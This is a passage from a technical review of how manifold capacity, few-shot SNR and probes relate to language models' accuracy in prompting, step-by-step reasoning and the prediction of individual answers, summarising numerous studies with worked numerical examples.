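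Soft prompts were also an exception to the link between capacity and accuracy. A soft prompt is a set of vectors, optimised for a task by gradient descent, that is placed before the input in place of words. Soft prompts gave higher accuracy than demonstrations on all three tasks, but lower last-token capacity in the later layers.

The mismatch between capacity and accuracy was largest when the choice of demonstrations varied. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10 percent to about 60 percent depending on which sentences the prompt contained, while final-layer capacity barely changed. The five worst prompts had almost the same capacity as the five best in every layer, and even the worst had clearly higher capacity than the instruction did.

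A model that always answered "joy" would be right 20 percent of the time, so confusion between similar sentiments is unlikely to fully explain an accuracy below 10 percent. In the worst runs, the model probably often produced a word that was not one of the five labels, which counts as an error however well the clouds are separated.

Kirsanov and colleagues also changed the labels in the demonstrations. In one version they swapped them consistently, for example labeling joyful sentences "anger". Accuracy was low whether they scored the answers by the swapped labels or the original ones, but last-token capacity was similar to that with correct labels. Capacity depends on which sentences are grouped together, not on the groups' names, so a model could have high capacity and still label every sentence wrongly.

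In another version, arbitrary letters replaced the category names. Last-token capacity was much lower and the model needed more demonstrations to become accurate, so accuracy did vary with capacity. Some prompting failures therefore come from the representation itself.

At the sentence level, by contrast, demonstrations raised capacity in the early and middle layers by about the same amount whether their labels were correct, swapped or replaced with letters. The instruction had little effect in these layers. The gain therefore came mainly from reading other sentences of the same kind. Demonstrations of a different task, such as sorting by topic, also raised capacity for sentiment, though by less than demonstrations of sentiment did.

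### Why the theory survives

Capacity theory describes how easily some hyperplane can separate the classes, while the output layer uses particular hyperplanes. Rotating all the last-token activations about the origin in the same way would preserve every distance and angle between them, so capacity, the few-shot SNR and directional CDNV would not change. But the output weights would no longer point in the right directions, and a random rotation would almost certainly ruin the model's answers.

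Therefore, no measure that depends only on distances and angles among the activations can determine the accuracy of a fixed readout. A linear probe trained after the rotation would work as well as before, and so would a prototype classifier, because its weights rotate with the activations. This is why geometry could predict the prototype classifier's accuracy word by word in Qwen3-32B.

Kirsanov and colleagues infer poor readout alignment from the combination of high capacity and wrong answers. They did not measure alignment directly, and they suggest comparing the output layer with independently trained classifiers in future work. Their experiments also don't show how much of the lost accuracy came from weights that point in the wrong direction, a bias towards one label, or words outside the list.

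The study covers only one kind of task, sorting short texts into a fixed set of categories. It replicated its single-task results on two public datasets, AG News and TREC, and on a second model, Gemma 2 2B, but both models are small base models from 2024. Longer answers, such as worked solutions, would need other measures.

The study's explanations of why capacity changed are weaker than its capacity results because they rely on simplified measures of geometry. It measures dimension by the participation ratio and radius by the largest distance between any two points in a cloud. This radius is not normalised, and a single unusual sentence can determine it. Capacity cannbe calculated from these two measures, as it can from the effective radius and dimension in GLUE. For example, when the demonstrations were for a different task, adding more of them lowered capacity in the final layers, even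 though dimension also fell, which alone should have raised capacity. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute the loss to changes in how the clouds lie relative to one another.

### Measuring the alignment

Yang and colleagues measured separability and alignment separately in seven Llama and Gemma models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used six public datasets, including film reviews and sentence pairs where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. They used the held-out accuracy of a linear probe as a stand-in for S*. One of their alignment measures projects the difference between two class centroids onto the direction w_A − w_B and divides it by the variance along that direction. This is similar to the inverse of directional CDNV, but it uses the model's decision direction instead of the line joining the centroids.

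In Llama 2 70B, eight demonstrations raised accuracy by about 80 percentage points compared with none. Alignment also rose sharply, but probe accuracy hardly changed. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 4 to 24 produced the same pattern on a smaller scale, as did choosing demonstrations similar to the test sentence.

This is compatible with the finding that demonstrations raise capacity. Capacity can keep rising after a probe's accuracy is close to 100 percent, so demonstrations can make the clouds easier to separate without improving the probe much.

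An intervention gives stronger evidence than these comparisons. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Induction heads match the current token to its earlier occurrences and copy what came next, such as the label that followed an earlier "Answer:". When Yang and colleagues switched off the 10 percent of heads that behaved most like induction heads, accuracy fell from 80.6 to 2.5 percent, although the classes remained about as separable as before. Switching off an equal number of randomly chosen heads left accuracy at 79.1 percent.

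An accuracy of 2.5 percent again suggests that the model mostly stopped producing labels. Alignment in this broad sense includes answering in the expected form as well as choosing the correct label.

Separability develops in earlier layers than alignment. In the models Yang and colleagues studied, probe accuracy rose in the early layers and levelled off before alignment increased. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) found the same order on three datasets. A geometric measurement in a middle layer may therefore show that the classes are distinct well before the output layer could produce their labels.

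A measure of alignment would be most useful for explaining failures and choosing remedies. It would be less useful for forecasting accuracy, because the more fully it describes the output layer's decisions, the closer computing it comes to running the model and counting the correct answers. For example, one of the measures of Yang and colleagues applies the output layer directly to a layer's activations, and at the last layer this measure equals the model's accuracy. Yang and colleagues did not compare individual random sets of demonstrations, so whether alignment accounts for the range from 10 to 60 percent remains untested.

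### Replacing or correcting the readout

If the output layer limits accuracy, a different readout of the same activations should do better. In *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) replaced the output layer with a nearest-centroid classifier, computing each class's centroid from the final activations of 16 labelled prompts. Across six models and ten datasets, this improved classification scores by about 20 percent over the strongest alternative.

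In one of the models, OPT-2.7B, adding demonstrations reduced the overlap between classes along the directions that the centroid classifier uses, but not along the directions of the label tokens. This disagrees with the steady gain in alignment that Yang and colleagues report. This may be because the models differ, since OPT-2.7B is much smaller than Llama 2 70B.

A model can sometimes answer more accurately without better weights. Suppose the output direction is perfect for the two clouds whose centroids are 6σ apart, but something common to all prompts shifts both clouds by 3σ towards label A. The centroid of class B then lies on the boundary, and the model mislabels half of that class's examples. Subtracting a constant from A's score would correct the error.

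Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, measured how much of the loss such corrections could recover. They asked five speech language models to classify recordings as happy, sad, angry or neutral, then trained two linear readouts at the position where the model answers. One used only the relative scores of the four answer options, and the other used the full activation. The table gives the mean over the five models and two collections of recordings, and two models' results on one collection.

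| Readout | Mean | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-MM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 47% | 70% | 28% |
| Trained on the option scores | 57% | 90% | 35% |
| Trained on the full activation | 75% | 96% | 72% |

Qwen2-Audio's scores contained most of the information, but the model weighted them poorly. In Phi-4-MM, most of the information never reached the scores, so adjusting them could not recover it. Correcting each model's average bias toward certain options, without using any labels, raised accuracy by 1 to 14 points in all ten cases.

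Peng and Nuchged also tested whether the models used the emotional information outside the option directions. They replaced that part of the activation with the corresponding part from a recording of the same speaker saying the same words with a different emotion. This changed at most about 2 percent more answers than replacing a random part, so the models made little use of that information.

Text models show similar gaps. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), the task was to classify the capabilities that a query requires. Linear probes got all three labels right for 94 percent of queries, compared with 68 percent when the model answered in words after four examples. The probes may have done better partly because they learned the categories from labelled queries, while the model had only the four examples. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) avoids this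 problem by comparing two prompt formats. The models formed about equally good representations of a new structure in both formats, but predicted the next step much less well in one.

### When the gap closes

Poor alignment can improve as a language model trains. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tracked alignment through the pretraining of Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints. They tested whether the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". After 512 training steps, about 0.4 percent of the total, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was no better than chance. On several tasks, the model later matched the probe's accuracy.

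In small models, raising the learning rate of just the output layer closed a similar gap sooner, though He and colleagues trained only one model per setting. Geometry may therefore predict accuracy better for answers that models train on constantly during pretraining, such as verb forms, than for answers such as "surprise" after "Category:".

Geometry can also track prompted accuracy when each cloud represents a task instead of an answer class. In *From Compression to Expansion*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave models demonstrations of simple tasks, such as capitalizing a letter or naming the next letter. Each cloud contained the activations for many prompts of one task. For each pair of tasks, they computed the plain CDNV, the ratio of spread to distance.

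This ratio fell and accuracy rose with more demonstrations or larger models. Making some of the demonstrations wrong increased the ratio. Accuracy stayed almost the same until about 40 percent of them were wrong, then dropped quickly. Up to about 40 percent, the ratio in the most compact layer remained below 1.

The result is compatible with the failures of capacity, because the two analyses measure different things. A model that cannot distinguish the task of capitalising a letter from the task of naming the next one will often answer wrongly, whatever its output layer does. In the sentiment experiments, the clouds contained sentences with different correct answers, and a model could separate those without labelling them correctly. Jiang and colleagues show only that the ratio and accuracy change together over a few conditions, and they give no formula for the error rate.

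None of these studies computed the few-shot SNR for a prompted model. Work on capacity in large language models is still "nascent", according to *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which measures how capacity changes while a model reasons.

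## What does capacity show while a language model reasons step by step?

In the prompting experiments, models answered with a single label. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The model computes new activations for each token, so capacity can rise and fall as it writes. Chun, Polo and Chung tracked these changes in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

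### Two tasks with known intermediate values

The first task is to evaluate a nested Boolean expression, which combines the values True and False with the operators "and", "or" and "xor" (true if exactly one of its two inputs is true). The main dataset has 256 expressions, half of them true. Each expression has 31 operations, and the expressions differ only in their operators and starting values.

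The prompt contains instructions to solve the operations in numbered order and to write a header, a "Logic" line and a "Result" line for each. With this format, the main model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, gave the right final value for 254 of the 256 expressions. When it had to answer immediately, it was right 59 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent, so it needed the written steps.

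In the second task, the model decides whether an applicant is eligible. A short paragraph gives the applicant's age, income, credit score and savings, along with irrelevant details. The model compares each of these four facts with a threshold, combines the results in pairs using "and" or "or", and then combines the two resulting values into a decision. This dataset also has 256 items. A script chose the correct outcome of all seven steps before generating each paragraph, so the true value of every step is known.

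### Following one expression

Consider a small expression with three steps:

[03]: ([01]: (True and False) or [02]: (True xor False))

Step 1 evaluates to False, and steps 2 and 3 evaluate to True. For step 1, the model writes the header, then "Logic: True and False", then "Result: False". The colon after "Result" appears in every solution just before the value. Chun, Polo and Chung used fixed text like this as markers to compare the same point across solutions of different lengths.

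To follow step 1, they took each item's activation at one marker and sorted these activations into two groups by the true value of step 1. The example goes into the False group. They computed the capacity of the two groups with the projection method used in GLUE, then did the same at the next marker. The example is still in the False group for step 1 when the model reaches step 3. To follow step 2, they regrouped the same activations by the true value of step 2, which puts the example in the True group.

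With two groups, capacity is 2 divided by the critical dimension. For 256 items with random labels, Cover's count gives a critical dimension of about 128, so capacity is about 0.016.

### A rise, a fall and a smaller rise

In layer 20 of Ministral, the capacity for a step rose sharply just before the model wrote the step's result, then fell back to near its baseline. It rose again, by a smaller amount, when the model worked on the later step that used the result. In the example, the capacity for step 1 would peak before "Result: False", fall during step 2, and rise again during step 3.

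The first rise began in layers 13 to 15 at the header and "Logic" markers and spread to all layers at the "Result" marker. Afterwards, the early layers kept some of the increase while the deeper layers lost it.

The eligibility task produced the same pattern, even when the model explained each step in free wording instead of a fixed format. The Boolean results also held in two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and gpt-oss-20b.

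Chun, Polo and Chung also trained linear probes (support vector machines and logistic regression classifiers) on the same activations. Like capacity, probe accuracy peaked when the model solved a step. But it stayed above 90 percent while the model solved the next two steps, when capacity was already close to its baseline.

### Computing a value or preparing to write it

The first rise comes just before the model writes "True" or "False". The model can write the correct word only if its activations differ between the two cases by the last layer, so some rise near that point is unavoidable. At the "Result" marker, the direction that separates True from False was also nearly the same for every step, as one would expect if that direction controls which word comes next.

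Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found a similar rise and fall in probe accuracy as Qwen3.5-4B worked on puzzles with several candidate answers. The probe's accuracy at identifying the final answer was 18 percent, about chance, sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion. It rose to 86 percent one token before the answer and fell to 39 percent two tokens after it.

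They then looked at positions just before the model named a wrong candidate. Probes identified that candidate 97 percent of the time but the eventual answer only 22 percent of the time. In Qwen3-8B, however, on multiple-choice exam questions and with a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate mentioned.

In the Boolean task, the value the model has computed is also the next word it will write, so the first rise could reflect either computing the value or preparing to write it. The rise in the middle layers at earlier markers is better evidence of computation, because the model is still several tokens away from writing the result.

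The capacity for steps 1 and 2 still showed its second rise when Chun, Polo and Chung removed those steps' values from the "Logic" line of step 3, which normally repeats them. This control tested whether the capacity rises only because the model is about to write the values again. In one variant, the line gave only the step numbers, as in "[01] or [02]", and the rise did not differ significantly from the normal one. In the other, the model wrote fifteen asterisks instead. The second rise also remained when they masked the same lines in the eligibility task.

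During the second rise, the activations carry information about the two inputs themselves, not only about the output. If the inputs of an "and" or an "or" are evenly split between True and False, the output matches any one input in three quarters of cases, so separating the outputs partly separates the inputs. This overlap could explain part of the rise, but it should also make the directions that separate the first and second inputs point roughly the same way. Chun, Polo and Chung found that these directions are slightly opposed.

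Even in the control, the model may have relied on the text to keep the earlier values in its activations, because each earlier step still has its own "Result" line that the model can attend to. The model's attention to an earlier result correlated at 0.72 with that result's capacity at the time, which fits this explanation.

Experiments that edit the written steps show that models use them in this way. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small Qwen model to multiply numbers digit by digit, then changed an intermediate value. In one case, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model gave 8493 × 7 as 59471, as the altered digit implied, instead of the correct 59451. The model sometimes ignored such edits, for example when it multiplied by 1 and could copy the other number.

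### Retained information and ready information

Chun, Polo and Chung propose that probes and capacity detect two states of information. High probe accuracy shows that the model has retained a value somewhere in its activations, while high capacity shows that the value is in a form that later computation can easily use. In their account, the model puts a value into this form when a step requires it, then compresses it to make room for the next step.

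However, the two measures can diverge without two states. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two Gaussian clouds in a plane. The clouds differ only in horizontal position, so vertical spread doesn't affect a classifier that uses the horizontal coordinate.

Suppose each centroid is two horizontal standard deviations from the boundary. The best linear classifier is then 97.7 percent accurate, whatever the vertical spread. A classifier that sees only a projection onto a line at 45 degrees does worse as that spread grows:

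| Vertical spread relative to horizontal | Best classifier | After 45-degree projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 92% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 58% |

Capacity depends on how well classes stay separable under random projections, so spread unrelated to the classes can lower it. This may happen during reasoning. When the model starts a new step, its activations begin to vary with that step's inputs. This adds spread unrelated to the value from an earlier step, which can lower that value's capacity even if the difference between its True and False groups is unchanged.

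Capacity is also much more sensitive to exceptions than probe accuracy is, so a moderately noisy representation can have high probe accuracy and near-baseline capacity. Suppose one dominant direction separates True from False but puts a tenth of the 256 items on the wrong side, and all other variation is random. A probe that reads this direction is 90 percent accurate. Capacity requires a hyperplane that classifies every item correctly, and that hyperplane must use many other directions to correct the 26 exceptions. The critical dimension is then about 65 and the capacity about 0.03, which is only twice the value for random labels. Two tight, well-separated clouds can reach a capacity of 4.

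Chun, Polo and Chung suggest that the model rotates an old value out of the directions it uses for computation. Consistent with this, the direction that separated True from False when the model solved a step was mostly perpendicular to the direction that separated them when a later step depended on the result. But rotation alone does not change capacity, so the difference between True and False must also have shrunk relative to the other variation or become less consistent across items.

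#### Does the model need high capacity?

The second rise in capacity shows that the earlier values are separable when the model computes the later step. Chun, Polo and Chung conclude that this separability is necessary for the computation, but the rise doesn't establish that. High capacity means that many different readouts could recover a value. A later layer needs only one, and training can fit its weights to a direction that few random readouts would find.

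Researchers could test the claim by adding variation to the activations that is unrelated to an earlier value, which would lower that value's capacity but leave its direction intact, and checking whether the model then gets the later step wrong. Chun, Polo and Chung did not alter any activations.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, ran this kind of test on a three-layer transformer that reasons through six internal steps without writing any text. In a two-stage arithmetic problem, the result of the first stage was decodable at all six steps. The researchers changed an input to the first stage, which made the answer wrong, then copied in activations from a correct run. Copying them at the first step restored about 80 percent of the lost accuracy, and copying them into the earlier layers at the second step restored about 70 percent. Copying them at later steps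 restored none. So information can remain decodable where changing it no longer affects the answer, which supports the distinction between retaining information and using it. Liang and Pan did not measure capacity, so their result doesn't show that capacity distinguishes the two.

Research on working memory makes a similar distinction between items a person needs now and items held for later. *Theoretical distinction between functional states in working memory* argues that items in these two states must differ in function, not just in how strongly neural activity encodes them. *A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory* tested this against behaviour and found that performance on the current trial was unrelated to how clearly neural activity encoded an item held for later. The Boolean study has no comparable test because its main model made almost no errors.

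### Correct and incorrect solutions

The table shows how many of the 256 items each model solved.

| Task | Model | All steps correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | Ministral 3 8B | 251 | 254 |
| Boolean | Qwen2.5-14B | 242 | 248 |
| Boolean | gpt-oss-20b | 170 | 200 |
| Eligibility, fixed format | Ministral 3 8B | 256 | 256 |
| Eligibility, free wording | Ministral 3 8B | 197 | 213 |
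| Eligibility, free wording | Qwen2.5-7B | 111 | 166 |

Ministral gave two wrong final answers on the Boolean task and none on the fixed-format eligibility task, so its main results contain too few errors to test whether capacity predicts them. The weaker runs contain many errors, but neither the main text nor the appendices compare correct with incorrect solutions. They report only that capacity rises and falls in the same way in these runs.

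The rise in capacity in Qwen2.5-7B could come mainly from correct steps, even though most solutions contain a mistake somewhere. If errors were independent, getting all seven steps right in 43 percent of items would correspond to about 89 percent accuracy per step. The rise therefore doesn't establish that capacity increases even when reasoning fails.

In the Boolean variant with asterisks, Chun, Polo and Chung found that steps with higher capacity had higher accuracy, and that a later step was more accurate when the capacity for its inputs was higher. Both capacity and accuracy were lower for steps nearer the final answer, so position in the expression could account for some of the correlation.

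Errors also lower capacity directly, because the analysis groups items by the true value of a step. If the model mistakes a false step for a true one, its activation probably resembles those of true steps, but the analysis still puts it in the False group. With one such error in ten items, the earlier calculation gives a capacity of about 0.03, however cleanly the model represents its own conclusions. Grouping items by the value the model wrote would remove this effect.

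Other studies have compared the geometry of correct and incorrect reasoning with different measures. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-8B's activations during correct solutions to recognise the kind of reasoning operation the model was carrying out, then applied them to incorrect solutions. The probes identified the operation almost as well in passages with factual errors as in matched passages without them, scoring 0.955 and 0.971 respectively on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

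*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) measured how far activations moved from one reasoning step to the next. Correct and incorrect solutions followed similar paths at first but diverged later, and they differed significantly in the move to the last step. Capacity could be compared in a similar way in the free-wording run of Qwen2.5-7B, which had 166 correct and 90 incorrect final answers, if the comparison used the same number of items from each group.

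## Can these measures predict a language model's answer to a single question?

Capacity, radius and the few-shot SNR describe clouds of points, but one trial supplies only one point, which has a position but no spread.

Suppose a formula accurately predicts that a model will answer 76 percent of the questions in a class correctly. Every question in the class then gets the same score, 0.76, including the ones the model gets wrong. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the standard measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Here every comparison is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as for guessing, even though the predicted accuracy is exact.

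Pooling questions from different classes can hide this problem. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in one class and 50 of 100 in another, scoring each question by its class's accuracy gives an AUC of 0.74 over all 200 questions, but only 0.5 within each class.

### Three scores for one trial

A trial can be scored by the position of its activation vector. In a prototype classifier, a trial's margin is its score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. The classifier is right exactly when the margin is positive, but computing the margin requires the true label, so it can't be used to forecast whether the classifier will be right.

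A forecaster can instead use the gap between the two highest scores, whichever classes they belong to. For example, suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian clouds with standard deviation σ in every direction and centroids 4σ apart. An item 0.25σ from the boundary has a 73 percent chance of belonging to the nearer class, and an item 1σ from the boundary has a 98 percent chance.

The few-shot theory also has a version for single items. Its formula averages over both the test example and the training examples. Fixing the test example and averaging only over the training examples gives

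mean of h = ½‖d‖² + d·e + ½(R_b² − R_a²)/m

where e is the item's displacement from its own centroid and, as before, h is positive when the classifier is right. An item displaced towards the other class has a negative d·e and a higher risk of error. This score needs the true label too, because e starts from the true class's centroid.

Another option is to recompute a class measure without the item and see how much it changes. For the plain radius, removing one of n examples at a distance r from the centroid lowers the total squared spread by r² × n/(n − 1), so the score is equivalent to the item's distance from the centroid. For capacity, removing an item can only raise it. If the item lies inside the convex hull of the rest of its class, removing it has no effect, so all such items score zero whether or not the model answers them correctly. The analyst also has to know which class the item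 belongs to.

The third approach gives each question its own cloud of points, for example by asking it in ten different wordings. Sampling several answers to the same prompt is not enough by itself, because the activation at the end of the prompt is the same every time and differences appear only after the model has generated some tokens. Ten points also underestimate dimension. By the approximate rule of Chun, Canatar and colleagues, in a layer of 4,096 units, a true participation ratio of 20 would be measured as about 6.7, and one of 50 as about 8.3.

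| Score | Needs the true label? | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Margin over the strongest rival | Yes | The model answers like a prototype classifier |
| Gap between the two highest centroid scores | No | The same, and items near a boundary are the risky ones |
| Change in a class measure without the item | Yes | Items that distort their class's cloud are the ones the model gets wrong |
| Spread over paraphrases or samples | No | An unstable representation goes with a wrong answer |

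The last assumption fails for firm misconceptions, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every wording of a question. The first assumption has only indirect support. Avidan and colleagues found that a prototype classifier's accuracy broadly tracks that of trained linear readouts, but a language model answers through its own output layer.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a score derived from manifold capacity or the few-shot SNR predicts a language model's individual answers. Existing tests on individual answers use simpler geometric measures.

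### Distance to the centroids of right and wrong answers

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used two classes: correct answers and incorrect answers. They gave a model a question followed by an answer and recorded the activation at the last token. From labelled examples they computed one centroid for each class. The score of a new question-answer pair is

e^(−a) / (e^(−a) + e^(−b))

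where a is its distance to the "correct" centroid and b its distance to the "incorrect" one. Computing the centroids takes labels, but scoring a new pair does not.

One study tested 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. No question appeared in both the training and test data. When the activations were reduced to between two and eight directions, chosen using the labels, the centroid score's AUC was within 0.02 of a trained linear probe's.

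The centroid score's advantage over the model's own output depended on the questions. One output-based score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to an answer being true when asked directly. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, P(True) had an AUC of 0.48 and the centroid score had 0.93. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 and the centroid score 0.91 to 0.97, so using the activations improved the AUC little or not at all. Cho and colleagues explain that a model states misconceptions confidently, so its output probabilities reflect the false belief.

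The scores also transferred poorly to other datasets. A probe fitted to TruthfulQA had an average AUC of 0.39 to 0.66 on the other three, depending on the model. On HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated and correct answers, its AUC was 0.18 to 0.47, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Training on several datasets raised the AUC on an unseen one to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models.

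In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labelled questions to find the line from the mean of incorrect answers to the mean of correct ones, then scored answers by their position along it. On 1,999 question-answer pairs from a school science exam, tested with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, the score had an AUC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model gave to the answer's words.

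Population geometry predicts this AUC well. The mean scores of correct and incorrect answers differed by 0.034, which is 0.7 times the standard deviation within each group (about 0.048). For two Gaussian groups, this gives an AUC of Φ(0.7/√2), or 0.69. The formula predicts how often the score will rank a wrong answer above a right one, but not which answers will be misranked.

Armstrong and colleagues also report a signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how consistently activations move in one direction across the 50 questions. This ratio is different from the few-shot SNR. The direction from "no answer" to "correct answer" had a ratio of 49 but identified the right option out of four 35 percent of the time, while the direction from incorrect to correct answers had a ratio of 9 and identified it 61 percent of the time. Activations move consistently when any answer follows the question, so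 a high ratio may have nothing to do with correctness.

In both studies the researchers supplied the answers, so the results show that activations differ between right and wrong answers but don't show that geometry can predict what a model will say. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each trivia question and chose the one with the highest score. The chosen answers were right 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for the model's default answers and 46.7 percent for a perfect choice among the five. They attribute the lack of improvement to the longer, freer format of the answers. The change from science to trivia may also have contributed, since they had found that directions often fail to transfer between tasks.

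### Before and during the answer

*Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (Du, 2026) tests a measure that is available before the model answers, the distance from a prompt's activation to the centroid of answerable prompts. The test set had 50 pairs of maths questions in which a small change made one question unanswerable, for example by asking for the largest prime. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this distance separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.84.

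Part of this separation may arise because the answerable prompts helped form the centroid they were compared with. Avidan and colleagues leave out the prompt being scored, but Du describes no such step. If 50 activation vectors are all perpendicular to one another, each has a cosine of 0.14 with their mean, while another vector perpendicular to all of them has a cosine of 0. The measured gap in cosine distance was 0.37 to 0.39, so this bias probably doesn't explain all of it.

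In ten pairs of factual questions, such as the capital of France now and in 2050, the score did not differ significantly between the answerable and unanswerable questions, but this sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. Even if the score could identify answerable questions, a model could still get them wrong.

Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, came closer to measuring a separate cloud of activations for each trial. They treated the activations for the successive tokens of a response as a path through activation space. Three Qwen2.5 models each wrote three solutions per problem for 86 maths problems (258 responses per model). The researchers computed seven features from the first fifth of each response, including the path's mean position, spread and average step length. They trained a classifier on these features to predict whether the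 final answer would be right, and tested it on new problems.

The AUC was 0.88 for the smallest and largest models and 0.77 for the middle one. The table compares the features with other scores, using slightly different data splits. LLM-Check is an existing method for detecting hallucinations, and perplexity measures how improbable the model's words were under its own predictions.

| Score from the first fifth of the response | 0.5B model | 7B model |
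|---|---|---|
| Seven path features | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| LLM-Check, from activations | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Output entropy over short stretches of text | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.55 |

The gain over the output-based scores is clear in the larger model, but the gain over the older activation-based score is only 0.01. The seven features also include the activations of the first and latest tokens, so the classifier is partly an ordinary probe.

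Much of the signal could also come from problem difficulty. Half the 86 problems came from the dataset's easiest level and half from its hardest. Given the accuracies Masoomi and colleagues report for each level, a score based only on level would have an AUC of 0.78, 0.84 and 0.80 for the three models. For the middle model, that is higher than the AUC of the seven features. Another of their measures, the number of principal components needed to cover most of the path's variance, separated easy from hard problems with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.96. Comparing right and wrong responses within one level would show what geometry predicts beyond difficulty.

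### Probes trained to predict correctness

To build a correctness probe, researchers label a model's answers as right or wrong and train a classifier on the activations. The probe has the same task as these scores but is not based on a theory.

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained small neural networks to predict whether a language model would solve a maths problem, using activations from just before the model wrote its first token. They tested two models on three sets of problems, with 10,000 problems for training and 1,000 for testing in each case. Each model solved exactly half of its problems, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The networks were right 60 to 76.4 percent of the time, and a BERT classifier that saw only the text of the prompt was right 53.5 to 69.1 percent of the time. The activations therefore added 1.6 to 7.3 percentage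 points, and most of what made success predictable was already in the text of the question.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied models that reach several intermediate answers as they try different approaches to a problem. They used probes to predict whether each answer was right from the activation at the end of that attempt. The AUC was above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths, but only 0.67 for an 8-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. Stopping the model once the probe was confident enough reduced token use by up to 24 percent without lowering accuracy.

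Many of Zhang and colleagues' best probes were linear, meaning they separated the classes with a hyperplane. Like the centroid scores, the probes did not always transfer to other kinds of problems. One trained on school maths had an AUC of 0.82 on similar problems but 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

As in few-shot learning, centroids do better than trained weights when labels are scarce. In GPT-2, Cho and colleagues' centroid score matched or beat the trained probe at every number of labels they tried, and reached an AUC of 0.69 with only 25 labels.

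### Steering an answer is not predicting it

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, changed a model's answers by moving its activations. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day is four days after Monday, and averaged the layer-28 activations over all questions with the same answer. The seven centroids formed a loop in the order of the week. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through them and called it an activation manifold. (It is a curve that joins centroids, not a class manifold in the sense of a cloud around one centroid.)

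They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 successive points on a path from one centroid to another and recorded the probability of each answer. The probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday when the path followed the curve from Monday to Thursday. When the path was a straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and some of it went to unrelated words.

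Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model normally produces. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. They found similar contrasts for months, letters and ages. They also ran the reverse experiment, searching for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of outputs, and the resulting path stayed closer to the curve than a straight line did.

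This is good evidence that an activation's position affects the answer, but in a steering experiment the researcher chooses that position. Predicting the answer to a particular question requires measuring where the model puts the activation without intervention. Even then, an activation near the Friday centroid suggests only that the model will answer "Friday", not whether that answer is correct. The published results are also averages over 16 prompts, so they do not show which questions the model would get wrong.

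A direction that predicts correctness well can be much less effective for steering the model. In Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues' probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.94. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote answers changed its error rate only from 61 percent at one extreme to 52 percent at the other.

### Right inside, wrong outside

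A behavioural dissociation occurs when two behaviours that normally occur together do not. Here, an item can be classified correctly from the model's activations, but the model answers it wrongly. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions (2025)* gives a way to find such items with two linear probes, one that predicts the true answer and one that predicts the option the model will choose. The candidates are items on which the first probe is right and the second disagrees with it.

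A probe will sometimes be right by luck where the model is wrong, so its accuracy on the model's errors needs to be compared with chance. In one setting in *Attention Deficits in Language Models (2026)*, a probe recovered the right value on 74 percent of the trials the model got wrong, compared with about 2 percent expected by chance. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs (2026)* traced one such failure to a single block of the network that replaced a correct count with a fixed wrong one, but the analysis used only one prompt per condition.

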